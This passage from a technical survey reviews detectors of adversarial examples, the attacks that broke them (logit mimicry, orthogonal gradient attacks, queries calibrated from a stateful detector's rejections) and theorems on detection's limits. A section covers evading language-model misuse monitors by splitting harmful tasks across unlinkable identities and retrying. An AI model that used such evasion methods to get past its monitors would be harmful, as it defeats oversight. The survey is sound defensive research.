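lead(i, x) = Z(y) − Z(i), computed on x

drop(i) = lead(i, x) − average of lead(i, x + δ)

Here δ is random noise, and the average is over many samples of it. The test flags the input if the drop for any class i exceeds a threshold. The operator sets a separate threshold for each pair of classes to get a chosen false positive rate.

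Tramèr and colleagues looked at the two parts of the drop separately. One part, s₂, is the lead without noise. The other, s₁, is the negative of the average lead with noise, so it is large when noise tends to make another class win. An adversarial example passes if s₁ + s₂ is small for every class. The following invented figures illustrate how different attacks fare if the test flags any drop above 3.

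| Input | Lead without noise (s₂) | Average lead with noise (−s₁) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural image | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Attack that seeks the smallest change | 0.5 | −6 | 6.5 |
| Projected gradient descent | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Projected gradient descent averaged over noise | 40 | 33 | 7 |
| Attack that copies a natural image's scores | 10 | 9 | 1 |

An attack that seeks the smallest change, such as Carlini and Wagner's, stops just past the boundary between two classes. The wrong class's lead is tiny, so s₂ doesn't flag the image, but a little noise pushes the image back over the boundary and s₁ detects it. Projected gradient descent instead keeps raising the wrong class's score until it runs out of steps, which produces a lead far larger than natural images have. Even if noise removes only a modest fraction of that lead, the drop is large.

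Roth and colleagues tested their detector against an attacker who knew about the noise. The attack combined projected gradient descent with averaging over the noise, and its success rate stayed low. Averaging was the right way to handle the randomness, and it reduced s₁. But the attack used the wrong loss function, one that maximised confidence and so left s₂ abnormal.

For the network and budget that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, a standard CIFAR-10 classifier and 8/255, the original paper claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. Their attack picks a natural image x(t) from another class and tries to reproduce its raw scores:

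minimise ‖Z(x′) − Z(x(t))‖²

This gives the altered picture an ordinary lead. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the attempts. A version of the detector that needs more computation, with ten sources of noise and thousands of noisy copies of each picture, caught 10%. Ten tests give more chances of a false alarm than one, so each has to be less sensitive. Tramèr and colleagues then averaged the same loss over noise, so that the scores would match with noise as well as without it. The detector then caught 0% of the attempts, which is below its false alarm rate on unaltered pictures.

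Roth and colleagues also derived conditions under which their test is guaranteed to work, but the attack shows that many adversarial examples don't meet them. Tramèr and colleagues left open the possibility that the test might work if combined with an adversarially trained classifier. Earlier work had found it hard to make such a classifier give one picture the raw scores of another, so the matching attack would probably fail against it.

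### Retraining a detector against each new attack

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently developed almost the same attack. They averaged the raw scores of natural images in each class, with and without noise, and pulled the altered image's scores towards both averages. They call this logit mimicry ("logit" means a raw score).

They also tested whether a better detector could use the same information. They replaced the fixed formula with a small neural network trained to classify images as adversarial or not from the raw scores with and without noise. When mimicry defeated that too, they trained a new detector on mimicry examples, then attacked it by adding its loss to the mimicry loss. Finally, they repeated the cycle 25 times. In each round, they generated 1,000 new adversarial examples against the current detector and trained it further on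 those and 1,000 natural images.

The table gives true positive rates on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 5%. A dash marks an unreported combination.

| Detector | Standard attack | Standard attack averaged over noise | Mimicry | Attack on this detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and colleagues' test | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% | – |
| Network trained on the standard attack | 100% | 93.5% | 1.6% | – |
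| Network trained on mimicry | – | – | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| Network retrained for 25 rounds | – | – | 83.1% | 2.9% |

The learned detector beat the original test on both versions of the standard attack, which on its own would look like a clear improvement. Retraining looks just as successful when judged only on mimicry attacks, where detection rose from 62.7% to 83.1%. But 25 rounds of retraining raised detection of attacks aimed at the detector itself by only about one percentage point, and the detector was still less likely to flag these attacked pictures than untouched ones.

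Hosseini and colleagues conclude that raw scores cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. This goes further than their experiment, which tested one ordinary classifier and a detector with two layers of 100 units. But the classifier can label pictures correctly without its scores reacting to noise in any particular way, so an attacker is free to change how they react. The same argument applies to any detector that relies on a side effect of today's attacks.

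### Why other designers' attacks failed

Hu and colleagues (2019) proposed a detector that seems to fix the weakness in Roth and colleagues' test. It accepts an input only if noise doesn't change the classifier's probabilities much and a few steps of gradient descent are enough to change the label. Natural images pass the second check because they lie fairly close to a boundary. An adversarial example that resists noise tends to lie far from any boundary, so passing one check makes it harder to pass the other.

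The designers attacked this detector with a loss function of four terms and gave three of them no adjustable weight. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that gradient descent could lower all four together. They were also suspicious because the standard attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time with one common loss function and over 32% with another, when the difference is normally a few points. The gap arose because the designers' version of projected gradient descent left out the sign operation, so the steps became tiny whenever the classifier was confident. The detector used the same code to count its steps.

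The successful attack has no combined loss at all. Tramèr and colleagues made an adversarial example x′ that the classifier labelled with high confidence, and then mixed it with the original picture x:

x(α) = α · x′ + (1 − α) · x

If the mixture resisted noise but lay too far from the boundary, they moved it towards x, and if it lay too close, they moved it back. By halving the interval each time, they quickly found a value of α that passed both checks. The classifier's accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector detected none of the adversarial examples.

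Yang and colleagues (2019) built a detector for adversarial audio in speech recognition. It transcribes the first part of a recording by itself and compares the result with the start of the full transcript. The two should differ if the audio is adversarial, because the alteration works only on the recording as a whole. Yang and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on the detector. One was nearly identical to the attack that later worked, but it sometimes failed even with no limit on the distortion, which is one of the warning signs from 2018. Tramèr and colleagues could not find the fault in that attack because Yang and colleagues had not released its code, but their own version always succeeded.

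The attackers altered the recording so that the network would transcribe the whole of it as a chosen phrase and the opening part as the beginning of that phrase. If they had used the network's current transcript as the target for the opening part, the two aims would have conflicted. The detector cut the recording at a random point, so they made the attack work for cuts at 25%, 50% and 75% at once, and it also worked for cuts in between. The median distortion rose from 41 without the detector to 46 with it, on a scale of 65,536.

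The most complicated of the five came from Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019). It combines three networks, a score with four parts, random sampling and a detector that rejects unusual class probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four parts made much difference to the label. On CIFAR-10, the system works from features that an ordinary pretrained network extracts from the picture. Tramèr's team altered the picture until those features matched the features of a natural picture from another class, which fooled the classifier and the detector every time, because everything the system computes from the features then matches too. The digit classifier was so random that it mislabelled even unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the same picture until the classifier mislabelled it.

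### Trapdoors and wasted perturbation

In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) tried to control which adversarial examples an attacker finds. During training, they planted a weakness in the network, called a trapdoor or honeypot. They added small patterns of 3 by 3 squares to training images and taught the network to give a certain label whenever that label's pattern appears. An attacker who later uses gradient descent to reach that label should end up exploiting this weakness, and the resulting image should produce much the same internal activations as the pattern.

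The defender knows the patterns and can record those activations in advance. If S is the average list of activations for images with a given pattern, and e(x) is the list for a new image, the detector flags the image when

cos(e(x), S) = e(x) · S / ( ‖e(x)‖ ‖S‖ ) > φ

The cosine is 1 if the two lists are proportional to each other and 0 if they are orthogonal. The decision threshold is φ. The detector had an area under the ROC curve of 0.994 against the one-step gradient attack.

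Before publication, the designers gave an implementation to Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers behind the 2017 study. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) reduced the basic version's true positive rate to 0% and the area under its curve to 0.02 without exceeding the original budget, meaning that the detector scored nearly every adversarial image as more normal than a natural image. Carlini also released a screen recording of the whole two-and-a-half-hour attack. Shan and colleagues responded by checking more layers and comparing only a random selection of units. In their tests of the amended detector, attacks succeeded 2% of the time at a false positive rate of 5%.

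Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, broke the amended version along with three other detectors that nobody had yet defeated. They began with the loss function that most designers used for adaptive tests, a weighted sum that does the same job as Carlini and Wagner's combined function G:

ℓ(x′) + λ · g(x′)

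The first term is the classifier's loss, g is the detector's score, and λ sets their relative importance. Gradient descent lowers the sum mainly through whichever term is easier to reduce. If that is the detector's score, the search may push it far below the threshold while the classifier still gives the correct label. Going further below the threshold does not help the attacker, and it uses up part of the perturbation budget. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste. Changing λ may only move the waste to the other term, and a value that works at the start of a search may not work at the end.

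They therefore dropped the sum and worked on one goal at a time. If the classifier doesn't yet give the target label, the attack takes a step that lowers the classifier's loss. Otherwise, it takes a step that lowers the detector's score. This selective version takes no steps to fool a classifier that is already fooled. But the two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, and then each step undoes the one before.

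The orthogonal version removes the conflict. Let a be the gradient for the current goal and b the gradient for the other. The attack moves against

a − ( (a · b) / (b · b) ) · b

which is a with its component along b taken out. Suppose a picture had only two values, with a = (3, 1) and b = (−2, 0). An ordinary step along a would lower both values, and lowering the first would raise the other goal's loss. The formula gives (0, 1), so the attack lowers only the second value. It makes slower progress on the current goal and, as long as the steps are small, leaves the other where it was.

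Besides the trapdoor detector, Bryniarski and colleagues attacked three others. Dense Layer Analysis is a second neural network that, like Metzen and colleagues' detector, takes the activations of the classifier's inner layers as input. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier with another one that is given a transformed version of the picture, and flags pictures on which the two disagree. The last detector uses steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images, to detect unnatural relations between neighbouring pixels. The table gives the success rate of the better of the two new attacks in each case. The budgets are on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.031 is the usual 8/255.

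| Detector | Designers' figure (budget 0.01, 5% false positives) | New attack, same conditions | New attack (budget 0.031, 50% false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoor | 2% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 87% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 93% | 98% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 99% | 62% |

At the larger budget and 5% false positives, the attack succeeded every time against all four. The last column shows that stricter thresholds would not have rescued them. Even a detector that rejected half of all natural pictures would have let most attacks through. (For the trapdoor detector at 50% false positives, the paper's text claims more than 99.9%, but its table gives 92% or 93%, depending on the budget.)

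The results for the trapdoor detector and Dense Layer Analysis are the most reliable, because Bryniarski and colleagues attacked the designers' own trained models and the designers of both confirmed that the attacks worked. For steganalysis, Bryniarski and colleagues used only the simpler of the two sets of pixel statistics and replaced the designers' classifier with a small neural network, so the figure shows that the statistics are unreliable but doesn't measure the exact published detector. Against Dense Layer Analysis at the smaller budget, the selective attack succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 37% for the orthogonal attack. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their method blindly as a standard test.

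Some designers continued to test mainly against attackers who ignore the detector. Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023), in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, trained a detector on measurements of how far and in what direction each block of a network moves its input. They also tested two adaptive attacks. One attacker learned only whether the detector had flagged an image, and the other knew which measurements the detector used. The second attack got 14% of previously detected images past the detector, and Karkar and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks do not circumvent it. But neither attacker had full knowledge of the detector, unlike the attackers who broke the four detectors of 2021.

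### Detectors trained on adaptive attacks

Adversarial training is the only method that survived the 2018 study, so designers had good reason to apply it to detectors. Yin, Kolouri and Rohde (2020) trained one detector for each class to accept natural images of that class and reject images of other classes, including those an attacker had altered to get past it. A classifier assigns an image to a class, and the detector for that class then accepts or rejects the image. This was the fifth detector that Tramèr and colleagues studied, and they at first expected it to withstand their attacks.

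Tramèr and colleagues found one mistake in the designers' adaptive attack. After fooling the classifier, the attack raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. Only the detector for the class the classifier had chosen could reject the image, so the attack used some of its budget on detectors that could not affect the result. Tramèr and colleagues instead fixed a target class, attacked the classifier and then that class's detector, and repeated this for every possible target. At a false positive rate of 5%, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%. In a second version of the defence, which has no separate classifier and picks the class whose detector gives the highest score, it fell from 55% to 37%.

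Unlike the other four, this defence kept some of its robustness. Doubling the number of attack steps and starting from ten random points lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point, and Tramèr and colleagues thought a better attack was unlikely to do much more damage. But even the 37% was lower than the accuracy an adversarially trained classifier achieves without a detector.

Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, responded to the 2021 attacks by including them in training. Their method, RADAR, trains only the detector, a full-sized image network, and leaves the classifier unchanged. They tested six network designs on CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers and 50 classes of ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

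Lapid and colleagues first trained the detectors on ordinary projected gradient descent attacks, which the detectors then recognised perfectly. Orthogonal and selective attacks still succeeded 84% to 99% of the time on average, depending on the dataset, at a false positive rate of 5%. Lapid and colleagues then trained the detectors for 20 more passes through the data, generating new orthogonal attacks throughout, and the attacks' average success rate fell to between 0% and 2%. In a comparison at a perturbation size of 8/255, the system with RADAR correctly handled 99.8% of orthogonal attacks, while the trapdoor detector, Dense Layer Analysis and the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector each handled 0%.

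This differs greatly from the outcome of Hosseini and colleagues' 25 rounds, and the difference may be real. Their detector took only a few raw scores as input, while RADAR's networks take the whole image and train on far more attacks. But in Lapid and colleagues' results, attacks generally became less successful as the budget increased, which is one of the warning signs from 2018. Some detectors missed up to 17% of attacks at other budgets, compared with at most 6% at 16/255. An attacker with a larger budget can still use an image that evades detection after a small change, so a poor search must partly explain the low figures at 16/255.

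After training, the attacker's loss levelled off within a few steps at a much higher value than before. Lapid and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but a stalled search would produce the same pattern. They report a step size of 0.03, nearly half the budget of 16/255, and steps that large can jump over the small regions where an attack would succeed. The adaptive tests also used the selective attack and its close relative, the attack that had produced the training examples. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust.

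The figures for the two adversarially trained systems therefore deserve different levels of trust. Independent researchers retested Yin and colleagues' detectors within months, and the 11% and 37% come from that retest. RADAR's figures of 0% to 2% come from its own designers. Retesting RADAR with finer steps, several random starts and a gradient-free attack would show how much of the gain is robustness and how much is the attack failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

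## Detectors that watch a user's sequence of queries

The detectors described so far judge each picture by itself, and most of the attackers who broke them had the network's parameters. A company that runs a classifier as an online service can keep the parameters private, and it sees every query, meaning every picture that anyone submits. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed that the service keep a record of past queries and try to detect the search that produces an adversarial example, instead of the finished picture. Researchers call a detector that keeps such a record stateful.

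An attacker without the parameters cannot compute a gradient, but can estimate one by sending many noisy copies of a picture x and comparing the answers. One common method uses the formula

∇ℓ(x) ≈ (1/(σn)) · Σ ℓ(x + σu) · u

Here each u is a pattern of random noise, σ sets the size of the noise, and the sum runs over n copies. Patterns that produce a high loss get more weight, so the sum points roughly in the direction that increases the loss. The estimate is accurate only if the copies stay close to x, and the attacker needs a new estimate after every step. If the service returns only a label, the attacker works near the boundary between two classes and records which side each copy falls on. Either way, the service usually receives hundreds or thousands of nearly identical pictures, which ordinary users seldom send.

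Stateful detection cannot catch an attacker who searches for an adversarial example elsewhere, such as on a substitute network, and submits only the result. Chen and colleagues therefore suggested combining stateful detection with a defence against transferred attacks.

### How Blacklight works

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes the detector that later researchers have mostly used for comparison. Four of Blacklight's six designers also worked on the trapdoor detector. Like other stateful detectors, Blacklight has a feature extractor that summarises each picture, a store of past queries, a measure of similarity and a response.

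The feature extractor sorts colour values into bins 50 steps wide, which removes most tiny changes. It then reads the picture as one long list and slides a window of 20 values along it. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, which give 3,053 windows. Blacklight combines each window with a secret random value, called a salt, and uses a one-way hash function to turn the result into a random-looking number that nobody can work backwards from. The top 50 numbers form the picture's fingerprint. Changing one colour value affects at most 20 windows, so two nearly identical pictures share most of their fingerprints. Blacklight flags a query if it shares more than 25 of its 50 numbers with any fingerprint in the store, which the service empties about once a day. At this threshold, fewer than 0.1% of natural pictures caused false alarms.

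Chen and colleagues gave each account its own store of queries and banned the account after a detection. They assumed that every new account would cost the attacker something. Li and colleagues replied that attackers can easily obtain many accounts. In their test of the 2019 detector, attackers who continued from other accounts succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. Blacklight therefore keeps one store for all accounts, so switching accounts doesn't help the attacker. It rejects the detected query instead of banning the account, which also does less harm to an honest user after a false alarm.

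In a static test with five attacks and four collections of images, no attack on Blacklight succeeded within 100,000 queries. Blacklight flagged four of the attacks after an average of two to seven queries, and the fifth after 19 to 48. In seven of the 20 combinations of attack and collection, the attack was too slow to be a real test, because fewer than half of the attempts would have finished within 100,000 queries even without a detector. On CIFAR-10, however, the median attack on an undefended classifier needed between 760 and 6,447 queries, so there the detector clearly stopped the attacks.

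The designers also tried several adaptive attacks. They added noise to the queries, rotated and shifted them, and took larger steps. One attacker waited after each rejection until the store was next emptied, so even the fastest attack took about three years. Another knew everything except the salt and changed pixels so that new fingerprints would not match old ones. On CIFAR-10, this used up the perturbation budget after 23 queries, or after 533 if the attacker kept the overlap just within the permitted limit. None of these attackers used the rejections to measure how different a query had to be to be accepted.

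### Learning from rejections

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that uses the detector's replies. The attacker learns from a rejection that a query was too similar to an earlier one, and from an ordinary answer that it was different enough. With enough replies, the attacker can find the smallest change that avoids rejection, even without knowing anything about the hash function or the salt.

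The attacker first looks for the smallest noise that passes the detector, because more noise makes the gradient estimate worse. In one CIFAR-10 test, the attacker searched for a noise size σ between 0.05 and 0.5, starting halfway at 0.275 and sending 20 noisy copies. If the service rejected any of them, the attacker tried 0.3875 next, and otherwise 0.1625. Ten rounds of this give a close estimate. The attacker then runs the ordinary attack with this noise and replaces any rejected query with a new random one. Feng and colleagues calibrated the size of the attack's steps and its search for the class boundary in the same way.

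They adapted six published attacks and tested them on 100 inputs for each combination of detector and dataset. PIHA is another image detector with a single store, and IIoT-SDA protects a classifier of malware on industrial devices. The table gives the range of success rates for the six original attacks, then the result of the most successful adapted attack. Where several adapted attacks tied, it shows the one that needed the fewest queries.

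| Detector | Data | Original attacks | Best adapted attack | Average queries when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
| Blacklight | ImageNet | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| Blacklight | Celebrity faces | 0% | 100% | 7,719 |
| PIHA | CIFAR-10 | 0–29% | 99% | 191 |
| PIHA | ImageNet | 0–28% | 100% | 1,892 |
| PIHA | Celebrity faces | 0–39% | 100% | 175 |
| IIoT-SDA | Malware | 0–91% | 100% | 615 |

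The fourth system was the 2019 detector, which bans accounts. It compares each query with the 50 nearest earlier ones from the same account, so every new account can make about 50 queries before it can be banned. Feng and colleagues spread the original attacks over several accounts. The attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time and needed between 2 and 21 accounts on average.

Feng and colleagues summarise the change as a rise in attack success from almost 0% to almost 100%. That is accurate for the best attacks on Blacklight, but one of the six attacks reached only 38% against Blacklight on ImageNet. The success rate against the malware detector also didn't start near 0%, because one original attack already succeeded 91% of the time.

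Blacklight made attacks only slightly more expensive. One attack on CIFAR-10 needed about 900 queries without Blacklight and about 1,500 with it. At the usual prices of online classifiers, the extra queries cost less than a dollar, and about $18 in the most expensive case.

Simple repairs did not help much either. Setting Blacklight to also reject queries that were less similar to earlier ones raised its false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Running Blacklight and PIHA together left success rates between 63% and 95%. Blacklight had the same weakness on text. It had cut the success rate of an attack that swaps words for synonyms in film reviews from 100% to 0%, but an attacker who calibrated the number of edits raised it to 78%, changing a fifth of the words on average.

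### Detection against false alarms

Some of the same researchers explained why a stricter threshold has a price. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, consider a detector that flags a query if its features lie within a distance τ of an earlier query's features. They assume that the feature extractor multiplies the distance between any two pictures by at least K₁ and at most K₂. If the attacker adds random noise δ to a picture, then

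detection rate ≤ probability that ‖δ‖ ≤ (K₂/K₁) · M / (1 − false positive rate)

where M is the average distance between two natural pictures. The proof has two steps. The noise moves the features by at least K₁ times its own length, so the detector can catch the copy only if the noise is no longer than τ/K₁. But a large τ also makes unrelated natural pictures count as similar, and for a given false positive rate τ cannot exceed K₂ · M / (1 − false positive rate). Substituting this limit for τ gives the result.

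The bound is loose because, even with almost no false alarms, it permits near-perfect detection of any noise smaller than the average distance between two unrelated pictures. The measurements by Hooda and colleagues are more informative. As the noise grew, both Blacklight and PIHA produced more false alarms when set to catch the same share of noisy copies, and on ImageNet both did badly once the noise's standard deviation exceeded 0.01.

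The attacker faces a trade-off too, because noise large enough to avoid detection may be too large for a useful gradient estimate. A stateful detector works only if no noise level satisfies both requirements. The 2023 attacks found levels that satisfied both for Blacklight and PIHA, and the stricter thresholds that Feng and colleagues tried did not eliminate them.

### Newer detectors

Later designers looked beyond the single most similar query. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, link each query to the most similar earlier ones and judge the shape of the resulting graph. An attack produces clusters of noisy copies joined by steps towards the class boundary, while ordinary queries are mostly unconnected. The 2023 attack succeeded 4% of the time on average against this detector, compared with 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA in the same tests. *AdvQDet*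 (2024) reports 0% for a detector that uses a specially tuned image network to compare pictures. The 4% may understate what an attack designed for the graph-based detector could achieve, because the 2023 attack learns to avoid close matches but does nothing to disguise the shape of the graph.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) addresses both false alarms and leaked information. Stills from a fixed camera resemble each other as closely as an attacker's queries do, and Blacklight flagged at least 96 of 100 sequences of such stills in each of two tests. The paper's detector first looks for similar queries, using hidden randomness when it rounds colour values. It then checks whether the classifier's confidence in the first picture's label follows a pattern over time. An attacker tends to create such a pattern by choosing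 each query based on earlier answers, which a camera does not do. The new detector flagged none of the camera sequences.

Lee and colleagues also report that the 2023 attack never succeeded against their first stage. But they used only 20 pictures from each dataset, and 20 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. Their version of the attack also seems to have been weak, since it never succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, whereas Feng and colleagues reached success rates of 82% and 98% there with the same two adapted attacks. Lee and colleagues also didn't test an attack that tries to hide the pattern over time.

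*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes an attack that evades Blacklight too, by randomising the queries it sends. In tests, Blacklight caught competing attacks 95% to 100% of the time.

### Language-model services

A user of a language model can split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, then combine the answers. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that such requests are much harder to recognise one at a time than ordinary attempts to make a model break its rules. They described monitors that remember a user's earlier requests as a promising countermeasure. Like the 2019 image detector, their monitors depend on users keeping the same account.

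*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who use identities that the service cannot connect. Blacklight dealt with this problem by keeping a single store for all users. That does not work here, because many honest users ask for the same harmless pieces, and nothing in the requests shows whether one person will collect all the answers.

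A monitor can provably still work if the attacker gets only one attempt and honest users return under recognisable identities, because the attacker's new identities then stand out. If honest users also arrive under new identities, the monitor cannot tell the two groups apart. Retries defeat the monitor even when honest users are recognisable, because for any fixed low limit on wrongly blocked requests, the attacker's chance of success approaches certainty as the number of attempts grows.

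In an experiment on 91 tasks, an attacker who learned only whether the service had allowed or blocked each request succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for an attacker with a fixed strategy. Sun and colleagues conclude that the service needs measures beyond better analysis of requests, such as reliably identifying users or making each new identity harder to obtain.

### Testing the response

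A detector's visible responses are part of the defence, so a test has to include them. Replaying a recorded attack shows how many of its queries the detector would flag, but a live attacker would change their queries after a rejection. The tester therefore has to run the detector during the attack, return every response a real user would see, and let the attacker use those responses to try again.

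A defender can hide its response to a detected attack, but this has drawbacks. Chen and colleagues suggested banning an account only after a random number of further queries, so that the attacker cannot tell which query triggered the ban, but the delay gives the attacker more answers. Feng and colleagues considered returning random labels instead of rejections, but an attacker might recognise these by their distribution. A random label may also be wrong for an unaltered picture, which gives the attacker a misclassification without having to change the picture. Any test of an injection filter or of a monitor for scheming must likewise specify how much feedback the attacker receives.

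## What has been proved about the limits of detection

Each break described so far defeated a particular detector, so a better design might have survived. A few researchers have proved theorems about whole classes of detectors. In the oldest of these, Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that if computing time doesn't matter, a detector can withstand changes to a picture only twice as large as a classifier can. Detection had been attractive in 2017 because noticing an altered picture seemed easier than labelling it correctly.

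### Robust risk with and without rejection

Tramèr treats a classifier and its detector as one system f, which returns either a label or a rejection, written ⊥. The system's ordinary risk is the share of unaltered pictures for which it fails to return the right label y, so a false alarm counts as an error. For a classifier that cannot reject, the robust risk at distance ε is the share of pictures that an attacker can get mislabelled by moving them no further than ε:

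robust risk = share of pictures (x, y) for which some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε has f(x′) ≠ y

Here d is whatever distance the threat model uses. A system that can reject gets credit for refusing an altered picture, but it must still label the original correctly:

robust risk with rejection = share of pictures (x, y) for which f(x) ≠ y, or some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε has f(x′) neither y nor ⊥

The condition on the original picture excludes a system that rejects everything. Both definitions concern the worst case, so a picture counts as a failure if even one alteration works. Robust accuracy is one minus the robust risk.

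### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr's main theorem turns any system with robust risk β at distance ε, counting rejections as successes, into a classifier that never rejects and has robust risk at most β at distance ε/2. The new classifier handles an input x′ in two steps:

1. Run f on x′. If f returns a label, output it.
2. If f rejects x′, search all inputs within ε/2 of x′ for an input z that f accepts, and output f(z). If there is no such input, guess.

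To see why this works, take a picture x with label y on which f is robust at distance ε, and suppose that an attacker moves it to x′, at most ε/2 away. If f accepts x′, it must give the label y, because x′ lies within ε of x. If f rejects x′, the search cannot come back empty, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x′ and f accepts x. The search may find some other input z first. But by the triangle inequality, a detour is never shorter than the direct route, so

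d(x, z) ≤ d(x, x′) + d(x′, z) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So z is also within ε of x, where f never gives a wrong label. The new classifier therefore labels x′ correctly in both cases. This holds for every picture on which f was robust, so the new classifier's robust risk is no higher than f's. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures is no lower either, because it copies f whenever f gives a label.

The same argument is standard for error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits every bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. Flipping one or two bits never turns one valid message into the other, so the receiver can detect up to two errors. To correct errors, the receiver picks the nearest valid message, such as 000 for 010, but this is reliable only for one error. In general, a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. In Tramèr's construction, natural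 pictures correspond to the valid messages, and the attacker's change corresponds to the errors.

Step 2 makes the classifier too slow to use. If ε is 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to nine levels within ε/2, which gives about 10^2931 pictures to search. Gradient descent might find an accepted picture sooner, but it isn't guaranteed to find one. However, the construction needs no extra training data, because it uses f exactly as trained.

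Limits on classifiers that hold regardless of computing time therefore apply to detectors too. Tsipras and colleagues (2019) proved that on certain tasks, any classifier with high ordinary accuracy must have at least a certain robust risk at distance ε. By Tramèr's theorem, any system that can reject must have at least that risk at distance 2ε. (Tramèr's paper prints ε/2 here, but the theorem supports only 2ε.)

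### From a classifier to a detector

The converse also holds for pictures. Given a classifier with robust risk β at distance ε/2, Tramèr builds a system with robust risk at most β at distance ε, counting rejections as successes. The system labels an input x′ with the classifier, then searches within ε/2 of x′ for any input that the classifier labels differently, and rejects x′ if it finds one.

Suppose this system accepts and mislabels an altered picture x′ that is within ε of the original x. Then the classifier must give that wrong label to everything within ε/2 of x′, including the picture halfway between x and x′. But the halfway picture is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier was not robust on x. The drawback is that the system also rejects natural pictures near a boundary between classes, and these false alarms reduce its accuracy on unaltered pictures to the classifier's accuracy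 under attack.

Tramèr states the converse for every distance measure, but the proof needs a point halfway between two inputs, which doesn't always exist. If distance is the number of changed words, nothing lies halfway between two sentences that differ in one word. The main theorem doesn't have this problem.

Certified classifiers give a practical approximation of this detector. For some pictures, they can prove that no change up to a given size alters the label, and a system can reject any picture for which the proof fails. Published results for these defences closely fit the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier guaranteed 39% accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector from other researchers guaranteed 37% at 8/255. At 8/255 and 16/255, the guarantees were 33% and 32% respectively. Tramèr takes this as support for the view that detection is only about twice as easy as classification.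 But the theorem gives less reason to doubt stronger results from certified detectors, because unlimited computing time would obviously help certified defences. One could certify any robust classifier by checking every nearby picture.

### A plausibility check

Since nobody can run the search on a real network, the theorem is mainly useful for checking published claims. Miller and colleagues (2019) reported results for a CIFAR-10 detector that amount to 75% robust accuracy with rejection, against changes of Euclidean length 2.9. If they were correct, Tramèr's construction would give a classifier with 75% robust accuracy against changes of length 1.45. The best classifier at the time reached only 30% at that distance. Either the detector's designers had made an enormous advance in classification without mentioning it, or their tests had missed many adversarial examples.

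Many designers report error rates instead of robust risk. Tramèr converted these with a cautious bound:

robust risk with rejection ≤ false positive rate + share of attacks missed + ordinary error rate

For example, Raghuram and colleagues (2021) tested a CIFAR-10 detector against adaptive attacks of length up to 4. The detector wrongly flagged at most 20% of natural pictures and missed at most 19% of attacks, and the classifier mislabelled 5% of unaltered pictures. These error rates add up to 44%, so the claimed robust accuracy is at least 56%. The best classifier had a robust accuracy of 10% at length 2.

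Tramèr applied the check to 14 detectors, two of them on two sets of images. Several appeared in earlier sections, and the others include those by Ma and Liu (2019), Lee and colleagues (2018), Xu and colleagues (2018), Jha and colleagues (2019) and Yu and colleagues (2019). In the table, "E" marks a Euclidean distance and "M" marks the largest change to any single value.

| Images | Detector | ε | Claimed accuracy with rejection at ε (at least) | Best classifier at ε/2 |
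|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Grosse and colleagues (2017) | 0.5 M | 98% | 94% |
| MNIST | Ma and colleagues (2018) | 4.2 E | 99% | 72% |
| MNIST | Raghuram and colleagues (2021) | 8.9 E | 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yin and colleagues (2020) | 1.7 E | 90% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | Feinman and colleagues (2017) | 2.7 E | 43% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | Miller and colleagues (2019) | 2.9 E | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | Raghuram and colleagues (2021) | 4.0 E | 56% | 10% |
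| CIFAR-10 | Ma and Liu (2019) | 4/255 M | 96% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | Roth and colleagues (2019) | 8/255 M | 66% | 79% |
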